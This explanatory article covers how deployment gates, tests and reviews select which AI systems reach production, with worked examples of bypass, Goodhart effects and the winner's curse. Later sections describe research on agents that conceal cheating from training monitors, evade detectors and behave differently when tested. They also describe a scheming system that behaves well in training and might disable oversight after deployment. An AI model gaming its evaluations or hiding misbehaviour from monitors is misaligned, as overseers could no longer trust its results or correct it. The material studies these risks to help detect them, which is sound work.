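# How deployment filters shape which AI systems reach production

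## What a deployment filter is and how it selects

A deployment filter is the series of checks and decisions that determines which AI systems reach users. The filter acts on candidates, which can be proposed projects, new versions of a model, or code changes to a product already in service. Each check or decision is called a gate. Some gates are formal, such as a safety review with a written threshold or a public agency's purchasing rule. Others are informal, such as a manager deciding whether to pay for three more months of work. Developers run some gates and their customers run others, so a system can go through a dozen gates without anyone having designed the series.

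Research on responsible AI has mostly looked at systems after their release. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, argue that decisions earlier in development shape which systems are released at all, and that researchers know little about those decisions. The systems in use are the proposals that passed through this filter, and they can differ from the full set of proposals simply because of how the filter selects. This selection effect benefits the public when reviewers stop dangerous systems, but it can also harm the public.

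### One project, from proposal to production

Suppose a software company wants to build a chatbot that helps people apply for public assistance. One practitioner in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported a real chatbot for the same purpose, which the organisation abandoned only at the deployment stage.

An AI project's first gate is the decision whether to build anything. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic and industry literature and sorted the reasons for stopping an AI project into six groups: ethical concerns; feedback from staff, users and outside groups; technical problems during development; organisational dynamics; lack of resources; and law. Few of the practitioners they surveyed used a formal process when deciding whether to build.

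A larger company would also ask what the system is for. One company that submitted a report to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme under which AI developers describe how they manage risk, has separate rules for "restricted", "sensitive" and "unsupported" uses and requires further review before deploying models with high or critical risk. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026.

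The chatbot team will probably pick a language model from a larger developer rather than train its own, perhaps after looking at a public leaderboard that ranks models by test score. The leaderboard acts as a filter because few buyers try the model in fortieth place. Whichever model the team picks has already passed through its developer's own filter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of the document. The step from research to internal deployment is a large one because staff then use the model outside its sealed research environment, with access to the internet and to the company's source code.

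OpenAI's rules also contain an evaluation threshold, a test result that triggers a requirement. The *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it releases a model that reaches "High" capability. People make the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

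At the software company, engineers test the chatbot on sample applications, and a colleague must approve each code change before it is added to the product. Someone signs off the release, and then the welfare agency's purchasing rules apply, which may require a security certificate or a documented evaluation. If the agency buys the chatbot, it is in production. Later changes go through code approval again but perhaps not through purchasing, so the version in use a year later may never have been through some of the checks that the original passed.

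### Improving candidates and choosing among them

If a reviewer notices that a chatbot misstates an eligibility rule, the team may correct the error, or the reviewer may end the project. Both outcomes raise the quality of what ships, but ending the project does so by removing a candidate rather than changing it.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 include an example of correction and one of rejection. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described failures that a long-running model had shown during limited internal use and that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in September the company decided on safety grounds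 not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. A rejected system can also be corrected and returned to use. Chappidi and Singh found several such cases, including the screening algorithm of the hiring company HireVue, which returned without its facial analysis.

Judging a gate by its results requires distinguishing correction from rejection. Correction helps each candidate that goes through the gate, regardless of what happens to the others. The effect of rejection depends on which candidates are submitted to the gate and what happens to those that aren't.

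### Soundness, bypass and gaming

A candidate can reach production in three ways. It can be sound, meaning that it has the quality the gate exists to check. It can bypass a gate that should have applied, as when an engineer with administrator rights merges a change that no colleague has read, or an office puts an AI subscription on a manager's credit card to avoid the purchasing department. The third way is evaluation gaming, which raises a test result without a matching gain in the quality that the test should measure. If the chatbot's developers learn which forty questions the reviewers use and tune the answers to those, the score goes up, but the chatbot answers applicants' other questions no better than before.

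An unreviewed system has bypassed a gate only if the organisation had one. Most participants in Chappidi and Singh's survey reported no particular process for deciding whether to drop a project. In five of the survey's cases, a system went ahead although the practitioner thought the organisation should have abandoned it. In one, the practitioner had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as fact, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". The client's choice worked as a gate that selected for the presence of AI.

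Behind gaming lies Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The common short version, which Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quote before formalising it, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, follows an earlier taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant and lists four mechanisms behind the law, all of which can operate at a gate:

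- Regressional: the score and the quality correlate imperfectly, so whoever selects on the score also selects its errors. The paper's example is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- Extremal: hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. Shorter chatbot answers may be clearer up to a point, after which they start to omit the filing deadline.
- Causal: the score and the quality go together, but pushing up the score does not move the quality. Careful teams may write long documentation; a rule that demands long documentation does not make a team careful.
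- Adversarial: someone games the measure deliberately, a pattern that *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces through real-world cases.

Only the adversarial mechanism requires intent. A team that tries twenty versions of its chatbot in good faith and keeps the top scorer is selecting for luck as well as quality, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Friction is the delay, work and uncertainty that a gate imposes on candidates, including sound ones. If sign-off takes four months, a small team with a good product may run out of money before it is approved. A false pass is a flawed candidate that a gate lets through. For example, reviewers might approve the chatbot because none of their sample applicants were self-employed, the one group it advises wrongly. The expected number of false passes depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that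 are flawed before any gate applies. Reviewers who miss three in every ten flawed candidates will let through three if ten flawed candidates arrive and thirty if a hundred do.

Adverse selection occurs when the people most eager to take up an arrangement are those the other side least wants. For example, people who expect to fall ill buy more insurance. The same problem can arise when teams are able to bypass a deployment filter. A team that suspects its product would fail has more reason to avoid review than a team that expects to pass. If flawed candidates do bypass review more often, the products reviewers see are better on average than those that reach users. The opposite is also possible, because a confident team may skip a slow review if it expects to learn nothing from it. Only evidence can show which tendency is stronger.

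### A thousand projects

In an illustrative case, 200 of 1,000 proposed projects are flawed and 800 are sound. Review stops 70% of the flawed projects that go through it, but its friction also makes the teams behind 30% of the sound projects give up.

In an example with 1,000 projects, 200 are flawed. In review, 70% of sound projects survive the friction and 30% of flawed ones pass by mistake. If every project goes through review, 560 sound and 60 flawed systems ship, and the flawed share falls from 20% to 9.7%. If 10% of the sound projects and half of the flawed ones bypass review, 584 sound systems ship (80 unreviewed and 504 reviewed) along with 130 flawed ones (100 unreviewed and 30 reviewed), so the flawed share is 18.2%. If 80% of the flawed projects bypass review instead, 172 flawed systems ship (160 unreviewed and 12 reviewed), and the flawed share rises to 22.8%, above the original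 20%.

| Case | Sound systems shipped | Flawed systems shipped | Total shipped | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Every project goes through review | 560 | 60 | 620 | 9.7% |
| 10% of sound and 50% of flawed projects bypass | 584 | 130 | 714 | 18.2% |
| 10% of sound and 80% of flawed projects bypass | 584 | 172 | 756 | 22.8% |

In the last row, fewer flawed systems ship than with no gate, but they make up a larger share of the market. If flawed systems do similar damage wherever they run, total harm depends on their number, which falls from 200 to 172. A hospital that picks one product off the market is slightly worse off, because its risk depends on the share, and the risk grows if the hospital checks less because a review exists. The filter's trade-off has also become poor, with 216 sound projects lost to keep out 28 flawed ones.

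If *f* is the fraction of flawed projects that ship by any route and *s* is the fraction of sound ones, the ratio of flawed to sound systems in production equals the ratio among the proposals multiplied by *f*/*s*. When every project is reviewed, that is 1/4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.107 (60 flawed systems to 560 sound ones). The filter raises the flawed share whenever *f* exceeds *s*. If a tenth of the sound projects bypass review, *s* is 0.73, and *f* exceeds that when more than about 61% of the flawed ones bypass it. This can happen only if review keeps some sound projects from shipping. If every sound project got through, *s* would be 1, and no amount of bypass could push the flawed share above the original 20%.

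Gaming a review can let as many flawed systems into production as bypassing it. Suppose every project goes through review, but developers of flawed systems learn the test well enough to halve the detection rate, from 70% to 35%. Then 130 flawed systems ship, the same number as when half of them bypass review, and they make up 18.8% of the 690 systems shipped. The official records would differ, though, because in the gaming case every system in production has a valid approval.

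Correction, by contrast, lowers the share of shipped systems that are flawed. If teams could repair half of the 140 projects that a full review stops and ship them as sound systems, 60 of the 690 shipped systems would be flawed, or 8.7%, compared with 9.7% under selection alone. The share falls only slightly, but users gain 70 working products.

### Gaps in the record

Replacing these invented percentages with real ones would require knowing what became of all 1,000 projects, including those that never shipped, and abandoned projects leave few traces. In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal, and 91 of those turned out to be cases of abandonment. In 77 of the 91 (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system. A search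 like this mainly finds systems that were withdrawn after deployment, and few that were abandoned before it. To fill the gap, the two researchers ran a survey. It drew 28 usable responses, which included 12 abandoned projects and 5 that went ahead against the practitioner's judgement.

Ethical concerns contributed to project failure in 81 of the 91 repository cases but only 3 of the survey's 17, where technical trouble during development was the most common factor, present in 14. Seventeen cases gathered through an open call in professional networks are not enough to establish the true proportions, but they suggest that someone who read only the public record would greatly overestimate how often projects stop for ethical reasons. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from what passed a selection.

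Failures after release leave more evidence, but the known ones are not a random sample. American law requires airlines and others in aviation to report accidents, but no equivalent duty covers AI in general, so the AI Incident Database collects incidents notorious enough to reach the popular or research press. Its maintainers tell readers to treat the collection as representative of "public incidents" only. MIT, which uses a language model to classify the database's reports, gives a similar warning about voluntary reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents, also says that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics. Only 48 of those incidents had a recorded response from developers, deployers or other parties. Failures less newsworthy than a chatbot insulting a celebrity, such as one wrongly discouraging eligible people from applying for assistance, may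 never come to light.

Incident counts also don't account for how many projects were deployed. In the 1,000-project case, the market with no gate would have more incidents than the market in which 80% of flawed projects bypass review, but a buyer choosing at random would be less likely to pick a flawed project in the market with no gate. Demonstrations can also mislead, because people may accept a system in a trial that they would not accept in daily work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, reports that its author knew of no earlier study that measured this difference directly.

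Researchers therefore work from partial evidence. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much of a winning score is luck, but not whether those assumptions hold in any company. In a controlled experiment, investigators know from the start which candidates are flawed and can trace a change in the survivors to the gate, though the setting is artificial. Audits of leaderboards examine real competition over real scores, but they cover only one gate, and a high-ranking system may still not be deployed. Software release records can show at scale which changes shipped without approval, and surveys of developers give some of the reasons, but the records seldom show whether a reviewer would have found anything wrong. Interviews and official records can show how purchasing rules work in practice and what it costs suppliers to comply. Case reports from AI companies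 come closest to the release decision, but the companies mostly choose which cases to publish.

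## Mathematical models of selection by testing

A developer can use a test to discard models that fail, or it can train a model until it passes. In 2025, alignment researchers debated whether these two approaches are equally likely to produce a sound model. A short calculation shows that the probabilities can differ greatly.

### Drawing again or training to pass

An aligned model pursues the goals its developers intended. In the calculation, a developer has a long list of ideas for training one, but only 10% of them work. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, uses it to train a model, and tests the model once, after training. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks another idea.

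Of every 1,000 models the developer trains, 100 are aligned, and 90 of them pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the odds before the test (1 to 9) by the ratio of the pass rates (0.9/0.1) gives odds of 1 to 1. Because 180 models in 1,000 pass, the developer must train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

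The developer could instead add the test to the training objective, so that training adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until it passes. A small change in the weights may be enough to turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. In that case, training will probably make that small change rather than the much larger one needed to produce an aligned model. Nearly every model then passes, and 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test. This 10% figure is a plausible guess because it depends on how training changes the weights, whereas the 50% figure follows strictly from the assumptions.

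The benefit of trying again after a model fails a test depends on how many attempts produce aligned models and on how accurate the test is. If only 1% of attempts produce an aligned model, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. If 10% of attempts produce an aligned model and the test is 90% accurate, the chance is 50%. Adding a second test that is also 90% accurate, with independent errors, raises the chance to 90% and the average number of attempts to about 11. But if half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is only 64%.

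The way tests are combined also affects which models pass. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) builds on an economic model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a project needs approval from either both of two reviewers or just one. Requiring both rejects more good projects, while requiring only one accepts more bad ones. If two independent tests each judge 90% of aligned and misaligned models correctly, requiring a model to pass both rejects 19% of aligned models. If a team that fails one test may try the other, 99% of aligned models and 19% of misaligned ones pass. When 10% of the models tested are aligned, a model that passes this way has a 37% chance of being aligned, which is lower than with a single test.

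Critics object that real attempts are not independent draws. The same community generates all the ideas, using similar data and methods, so perhaps most of them work or none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Drawing again until a model passes then achieves nothing, because one eventually passes whether or not the ideas work, and the chance that it is aligned is still 10%. Each failure is also evidence that none of the ideas work. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two has about a 1% chance.

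Defenders accept that drawing another idea helps only if some ideas work and others do not. They reply that some ideas would probably fail even if alignment were easy, so testing would still be useful. This is reasonable, but if a developer keeps drawing ideas until one passes, any uncertainty about the 10% base rate lowers the result below 50%.

Another objection is that developers blur the line between training and validation, which is testing used only to choose among models. They usually try variations on earlier versions that scored well rather than picking ideas at random, and they often keep pushing the score up after it has cleared the threshold. Defenders concede this too, but reply that a lot of trial and error remains, and that in ordinary machine learning overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

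Training on a test may also raise the base rate. In the example, training that makes the test worthless still beats drawing again if it lifts the share of aligned models above 50%. That could happen if the developer applies the test early, while the model is too weak to fake its answers, and the good behaviour lasts through later training. Training on the test could also backfire, because penalising each mistake that a model confesses favours models that hide their mistakes. Drawing again, however, means paying for more training runs. If each run cost $10 billion, 5.6 attempts would cost $56 billion, which few companies could afford.

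### How much of the top score is luck

Many gates rank candidates instead of passing or failing each one. This makes the gates subject to the winner's curse, in which the top score overstates the quality of the winning candidate on average. Arbuzov derives a formula for the average overstatement, and *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) derives the same formula for AI systems that revise themselves.

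Each score is the candidate's true quality plus an error. Assume that true quality and error are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances *T* and *V* respectively. The observed scores then have variance *T* + *V* and standard deviation *S* = √(*T* + *V*).

1. The highest of *N* scores lies on average *m*<sub>N</sub> × *S* above the mean, where *m*<sub>N</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.
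2. Only a fraction *T*/(*T* + *V*) of the variation in scores reflects quality, so the best estimate of a candidate's quality keeps that fraction of its distance from the mean.
3. The remaining fraction of the winner's lead, *V*/(*T* + *V*), is luck. The expected overstatement is therefore *m*<sub>N</sub> × *V*/*S*.

For ten candidates, the expected highest score, *m*<sub>N</sub>, is about 1.54 standard deviations above average. If true quality and test error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the scores, *S*, is 14.1 points. The winner then scores about 22 points above average, and on average about 11 of those points come from error.

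| Candidates | Spread of true quality | Spread of error | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 31.8 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 15.7 | 0.6 | 15.1 |

A test with four times as many questions would halve the error, as in the third row. The winner would score lower but be a better system on average. In the last row, the candidates barely differ in quality, so almost all of the winner's lead is luck.

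Picking the top scorer is still the right decision under these assumptions, because the winner is on average better than the others, but it is a mistake to treat its score as an accurate measure of its quality. Picking the top scorer can be the wrong decision if some candidates have noisier scores than others. Arbuzov simulated auctions in which ten bidders estimated the value of the same object with different precision. The most precise bidder won less than 1% of the auctions, and the least precise won 20.5%. A leaderboard that tested some models on fewer questions would favour those models in the same way.

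Using more judges reduces the effect of luck only if the judges make different mistakes. In another of Arbuzov's examples, a jury of AI judges scores 20 equally good models, each with a true success rate of 50%. With one judge, the winner's rate appears to be about 89%. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce this to 66%. Ten judges with strongly correlated tastes (0.9) reduce it only to 74%, and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 71%. Arbuzov chose these values as an illustration and did not estimate them from a real jury.

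Hu and Tang checked the formula against measurements. They had Qwen language models write four new versions of their own instructions at a time and keep the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored every version on 600 other questions to estimate the true effects. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 questions, the formula predicted what fraction of the winner's measured lead was real with an average error of 0.064. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the measured one. The normal version overestimated the real fraction when a few disastrous rewrites gave the measured distribution a heavy tail, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution has. With only 16 questions, the real fraction ranged from 1% to 51%.

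Accepting only apparent improvements adds to the overstatement if most changes are harmful. A change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the test's error still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the test overstates its effect by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first round were harmful, and only 4% to 39% improved on the current version, depending on the setting.

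The formula also assumes new test questions for every decision, but developers often reuse theirs. In the first round of 16-question tests, Hu and Tang found that scores overstated the gains from accepted changes by an average of 9.1 points. Their model predicted 9.0, although it missed by several points in individual settings. Once the current version had won on the same questions, scores overstated later winners' gains by 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. This is possibly because the current version's lucky score is harder for new versions to beat. That would keep out some harmful changes, but it could also protect a version that won partly by luck.

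Retesting the winner on a held-out test removes the luck from its reported score if the test resembles actual use. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which checking on separate data is not enough. An analyst fits a model to one part of a noiseless dataset and checks it on another. The model recommends the highest possible level of a treatment and predicts a result about as good as the true optimum, but the best level is lower and the highest achieves nothing. The model was accurate on the data as a whole but wrong in the region that optimisation selected, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The example concerns predictions about treatments, and a direct trial of the recommended treatment would have exposed the mistake.

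### When stricter selection stops helping

When test errors are normally distributed and independent, a higher pass mark always yields better candidates on average, though the score becomes a less accurate guide to their quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the correlation between score and quality declines only very slowly here as selection becomes stricter. When the errors have heavier tails, further selection can reduce quality, and in one constructed case the harm is unlimited. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which extremely good candidates are much rarer than extremely large errors, so a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from high quality.

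The effect of stricter selection depends on whether errors are independent of quality, as well as on the shape of their tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that stricter selection does not backfire if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. It also gives an example in which errors have light tails but affect only middling candidates, while the test measures very good and very bad ones exactly. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling candidates whose errors raised their scores, and a higher pass mark cannot raise the average quality of those that pass above the middling range.

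Something similar may happen in practice. Earlier experiments found that training a language model hard against a small reward model, an AI model that scores its outputs, eventually made the outputs worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found light tails in the reward models it examined, and it attributes the earlier result to error and quality not being independent. A developer who sees normally distributed scores therefore can't conclude that it is safe to select as hard as possible.

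### Penalties that favour concealed cheating

The candidates in the winner's curse formula have a fixed quality and don't respond to the test. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, models a system that adapts to its test during training. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, works through many tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat overtly, conceal its cheating, or report the task as unsolvable. A monitor, often another AI model, catches overt cheating more often than concealed cheating. Over training, actions that earn more than the average payoff become more frequent.

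In Hochberg's main example, completing a task earns a reward of 1. Honest work on a solvable task subtracts 0.05 from the payoff, cheating subtracts 0.01, and concealing the cheating subtracts another 0.02. The monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The table gives the expected payoffs before any correction and under three corrections that a developer might try. In the last column, the developer gives a reward of 1 for a report that a task is unsolvable, checks 20% of these reports, and gives no reward for those it finds to be false.

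| Action | No correction | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty plus payment for reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.99 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.97 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| Report, solvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Report, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

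Without a penalty, overt cheating earns the highest reward on every task. A penalty that withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating makes honest work the best choice on tasks that the agent knows it can solve. On unsolvable tasks, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating earns 0.87, so the penalty shifts the best choice from overt to concealed cheating.

Concealed cheating has a higher expected payoff than overt cheating whenever the difference between their detection rates (0.8 in the example) is larger than the amount concealment subtracts from the payoff (0.02). The monitor would have to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating to make it unprofitable on unsolvable tasks. An agent often can't tell whether a task is solvable, and the expected payoff of honest work falls with the chance of success. In the example, concealed cheating has the highest expected payoff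 once the agent thinks the task has more than about an 8% chance of being unsolvable.

A fine on top of the lost reward would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward to stop concealed cheating on unsolvable tasks, or 17.4 times if the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of episodes without cheating. If the monitor flagged concealed cheating no more often than honest behaviour, no fine would stop it.

Developers can also remove the reward for cheating, which doesn't depend on detecting it. For example, they might make the test files read-only, so that a coding agent can't rewrite them, and score its programs on tests it has never seen. Concealing an attempt to cheat then takes effort without raising the agent's score. But developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and their monitors may reveal mostly the flaws that lead to overt cheating.

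Rewarding reports gives the agent a better option than cheating on unsolvable tasks. In the example, a correct report receives a reward of 1, which is more than the reward for concealed cheating, while a false report on a solvable task receives less than honest work. But when the agent thinks the chance that a task is unsolvable is between about 8% and 35%, concealed cheating still has the highest expected reward. If the developer checks 14% of reports instead of 20%, the agent no longer cheats in this range, but it reports every task that it thinks has more than about an 8% chance of being unsolvable, including many that it could have solved. To find the right checking rate, the developer would need to know how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

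These results compare payoffs, and Hochberg also ran simulations to test whether training would find the action with the highest payoff. In the basic model, the agent learns separately for each kind of task, but a single neural network uses the same weights for all of them. What it learns on solvable tasks can therefore discourage reports on unsolvable ones. In 50 of 100 simulations with a single network, concealed cheating still dominated on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 training updates, even though the developer rewarded reports. The same happened in all 50 simulations that used Adam, a common training algorithm. When the developer began rewarding reports before introducing the penalty, the agent ended up reporting in 98 of 100 simulations.

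The outcome also depends on how often the agent conceals its cheating at the start. When only about 0.1% of its initial actions were concealed cheating, the agent had not switched to that strategy after 20,000 updates in 7 of 20 simulations. A penalty can therefore appear to work for a long time, possibly beyond the end of training. The model also treats detection rates as fixed, although training could make concealment more skilful. Nobody has measured these rates and costs together in a real training run, and Hochberg's separate reanalysis of 266 published runs does not provide those measurements. The model is useful for showing which quantities matter, but its percentages do not apply to any existing system.

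#### The divergence test

A falling number of detected cases can mean that an agent cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. To tell these apart, Hochberg proposes a divergence test, in which a developer runs a separate monitor on the same episodes and never uses its results for training or for choosing among versions. If the separate monitor catches more concealed cheating than the training monitor does, the expected difference between the shares of episodes they flag is

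(*d*′ − *d*) × *κ*,

where *d*′ and *d* are the rates at which the separate monitor and the training monitor detect concealed cheating, and *κ* is the share of episodes that contain it. In the example, the separate monitor detects 60% and the training monitor 10%, and 30% of episodes eventually contain concealed cheating. The expected difference is therefore 15 percentage points. After the penalty, the share that the training monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, which looks like success, while the separate monitor still flags 18%. An audit of about 50 episodes would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the separate monitor caught only 30% of concealed cheating, the audit would need almost 190.

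The test assumes that the two monitors catch overt cheating equally often and raise equally many false alarms. Otherwise they can disagree even when nothing is hidden. They can also agree while cheating continues, if the methods that fool one monitor also fool the other. Hochberg notes that in one experiment, models that had learned to evade one detector also evaded some detectors not used in their training. Evaluation awareness could also make the test fail, if an agent behaves differently when it recognises a check. A difference between the monitors is therefore evidence of concealment only after calibration on known cases, and the absence of a difference is only weak evidence that nothing is concealed.

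### Selection over several generations

Hochberg's agent goes through one course of training, but developers also build new models from the weights, data or outputs of earlier ones. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this inheritance. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which affects the model's test score, and a value, which is its true effect on the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but its value is negative.

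In one version, the beliefs come from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplies 10% of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs make up about 32% of the final population. The 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including those from other clusters. Some neutral beliefs fit this description from the start because the neutral cluster lies close to zero on both scales, so the simulation does not show that testing tripled the share of deceptive beliefs.

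A simpler version of the simulation allows a fairer comparison. If signal and value are unrelated, a quarter of the initial beliefs should be deceptive, but after selection about 35% are. The test removes beliefs that look bad, including harmless ones, so harmful beliefs that look good make up a larger share of the rest. When signal and value match perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remain.

In the simpler version, selecting more strongly on the score had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% over the whole range of selection strengths. New models in this version were exact copies of old ones, so descendants of a few early winners soon filled the population, and chance largely decided which beliefs they carried. When Eicher allowed beliefs to change randomly between generations, stronger selection raised test scores but slightly lowered the average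 true value.

Making the test track true value more closely during the simulation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Adding random changes and tests that adapted to common deceptive beliefs brought the reduction to 8.7 points. Using only the adaptive tests lowered the average true value.

Eicher treats beliefs as separate items with mostly fixed values and gives all evaluators the same criteria. No simulated model deliberately games the test. The exact percentages depend on where Eicher placed the clusters. The simulation supports the limited conclusion that an imperfect test of true value can leave a population with a higher proportion of harmful traits that look good, even without any intent to deceive.

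### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model is a way of predicting which motives an AI system will have after training. It uses a causal diagram, without payoffs or percentages, in which the system's behaviour affects its reward, the reward determines which internal computations training strengthens, and those computations influence behaviour in deployment. In this model, a motive is a computation that favours actions expected to lead to a certain result, whether or not the system has feelings or consciousness.

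Motives gain influence if they produce behaviour that training rewards. Several very different kinds can do this equally well:

- Reward-seeking, in which the system pursues reward itself. More generally, it may pursue whatever leads developers to select it.
- Scheming, in which the system pursues some long-term goal and behaves well in training because deployment would give it more power to achieve that goal.
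- A patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing test cases and pleasing users, each of which earned reward in some part of training.

All three can lead to the same behaviour during training, so a gate that examines only this behaviour can't distinguish them. They may lead to different behaviour in deployment. For example, a scheming system might try to disable oversight once it could, while a system with a patchwork of narrow motives might keep behaving much as it did in training.

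Systems with the motives developers intend can be at a disadvantage. If a coding task has a faulty test case, a system that follows the developer's intentions may earn less reward than one that satisfies the test. Before release, developers can test a system by offering it a high reward for an obviously harmful action. A reward-seeking system would accept, and the developers would probably retrain or reject it. A scheming system would have a reason to refuse, since accepting could prevent its deployment. This test would therefore remove reward-seeking systems more reliably than scheming ones. But a scheming system must distinguish tests from real opportunities, and a single error could expose it.

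The model does not show how likely any of these motives is, which depends partly on the motives training tends to produce before selection acts on them. Some researchers argue that scheming has an advantage because many different long-term goals would lead to it. Critics reply that counting possible goals is uninformative without evidence about which ones neural networks tend to learn. Many current systems also finish training without discovering forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, so the highest-reward behaviour does not always emerge.

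The order of events can also matter, because an early penalty may stop a system from ever trying a form of cheating that would have been rewarded later. The model also leaves out changes that happen when a system reflects on its own goals, or when copies of it influence one another through shared memory. Those changes could continue after the system has passed every test and been released.

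## Controlled experiments on what survives a test

Researchers can find out what a test lets through by screening candidates with one measure and then checking the survivors with another that they did not use for screening. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with programs that control permissions and one with trained language models.

### Choosing programs with up to 24 probes

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied small programs that must act only with permission. In one task, a program may take an action for a user who has agreed to it, but must stop once the user withdraws consent. The researchers started with a correct program, called the founder, and had a language model edit it over many generations. In most runs, they told the model to make the program more efficient without weakening its permission checks. In each generation, the model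 proposed two edits, and a gate chose among these and the program already in use. If several passed, the gate usually chose the most efficient.

This rule rewards programs that skip checks. In the consent task, asking the user takes 12 units of resources and acting takes one, so a program that asks once and reuses the answer uses far fewer resources than one that asks every time. Reusing the answer is unsafe if the user has changed their mind. In one set of consent runs, 60 of the 61 switches from a safe program to an unsafe one were to a program that used fewer resources.

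The gate used 24 public probes, three in each of eight categories, such as denied requests and changes of scope. Each probe was a sequence of requests and changes in permission, and a program passed only if it handled every probe correctly. Another 24 probes, which were hidden, covered the same categories with different details. They measured whether the chosen program took unauthorised actions, and they never influenced the choice.

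To isolate the effect of the number of probes, the researchers froze 432 candidate pools. A pool holds the current program and its two proposed edits from one generation, along with their costs and all their test results. The researchers could then calculate exactly how often a gate with fewer probes would choose an unsafe program:

1. A candidate that fails *m* of the 24 probes passes a random selection of *K* probes with probability C(24 − *m*, *K*)/C(24, *K*), where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*.
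2. The gate takes the cheapest candidate that passes, so an unsafe candidate wins if the selected probes miss all its faults and catch a fault in every cheaper candidate.
3. If every candidate fails, a fallback rule decides which program runs.

The formula in the first step gives these chances of a false pass for a single flawed candidate:

| Probes used | Candidate fails 1 of 24 | Candidate fails 3 of 24 | Candidate fails 6 of 24 |
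|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 56% | 29% |
| 8 | 67% | 28% | 6% |
| 12 | 50% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 18 | 25% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A few probes are enough to catch a candidate with many faults, but a candidate that fails only one of the 24 probes has a 50% chance of passing a test that uses half of them. When the test used all 24, no candidate that passed took an unauthorised action on the hidden probes.

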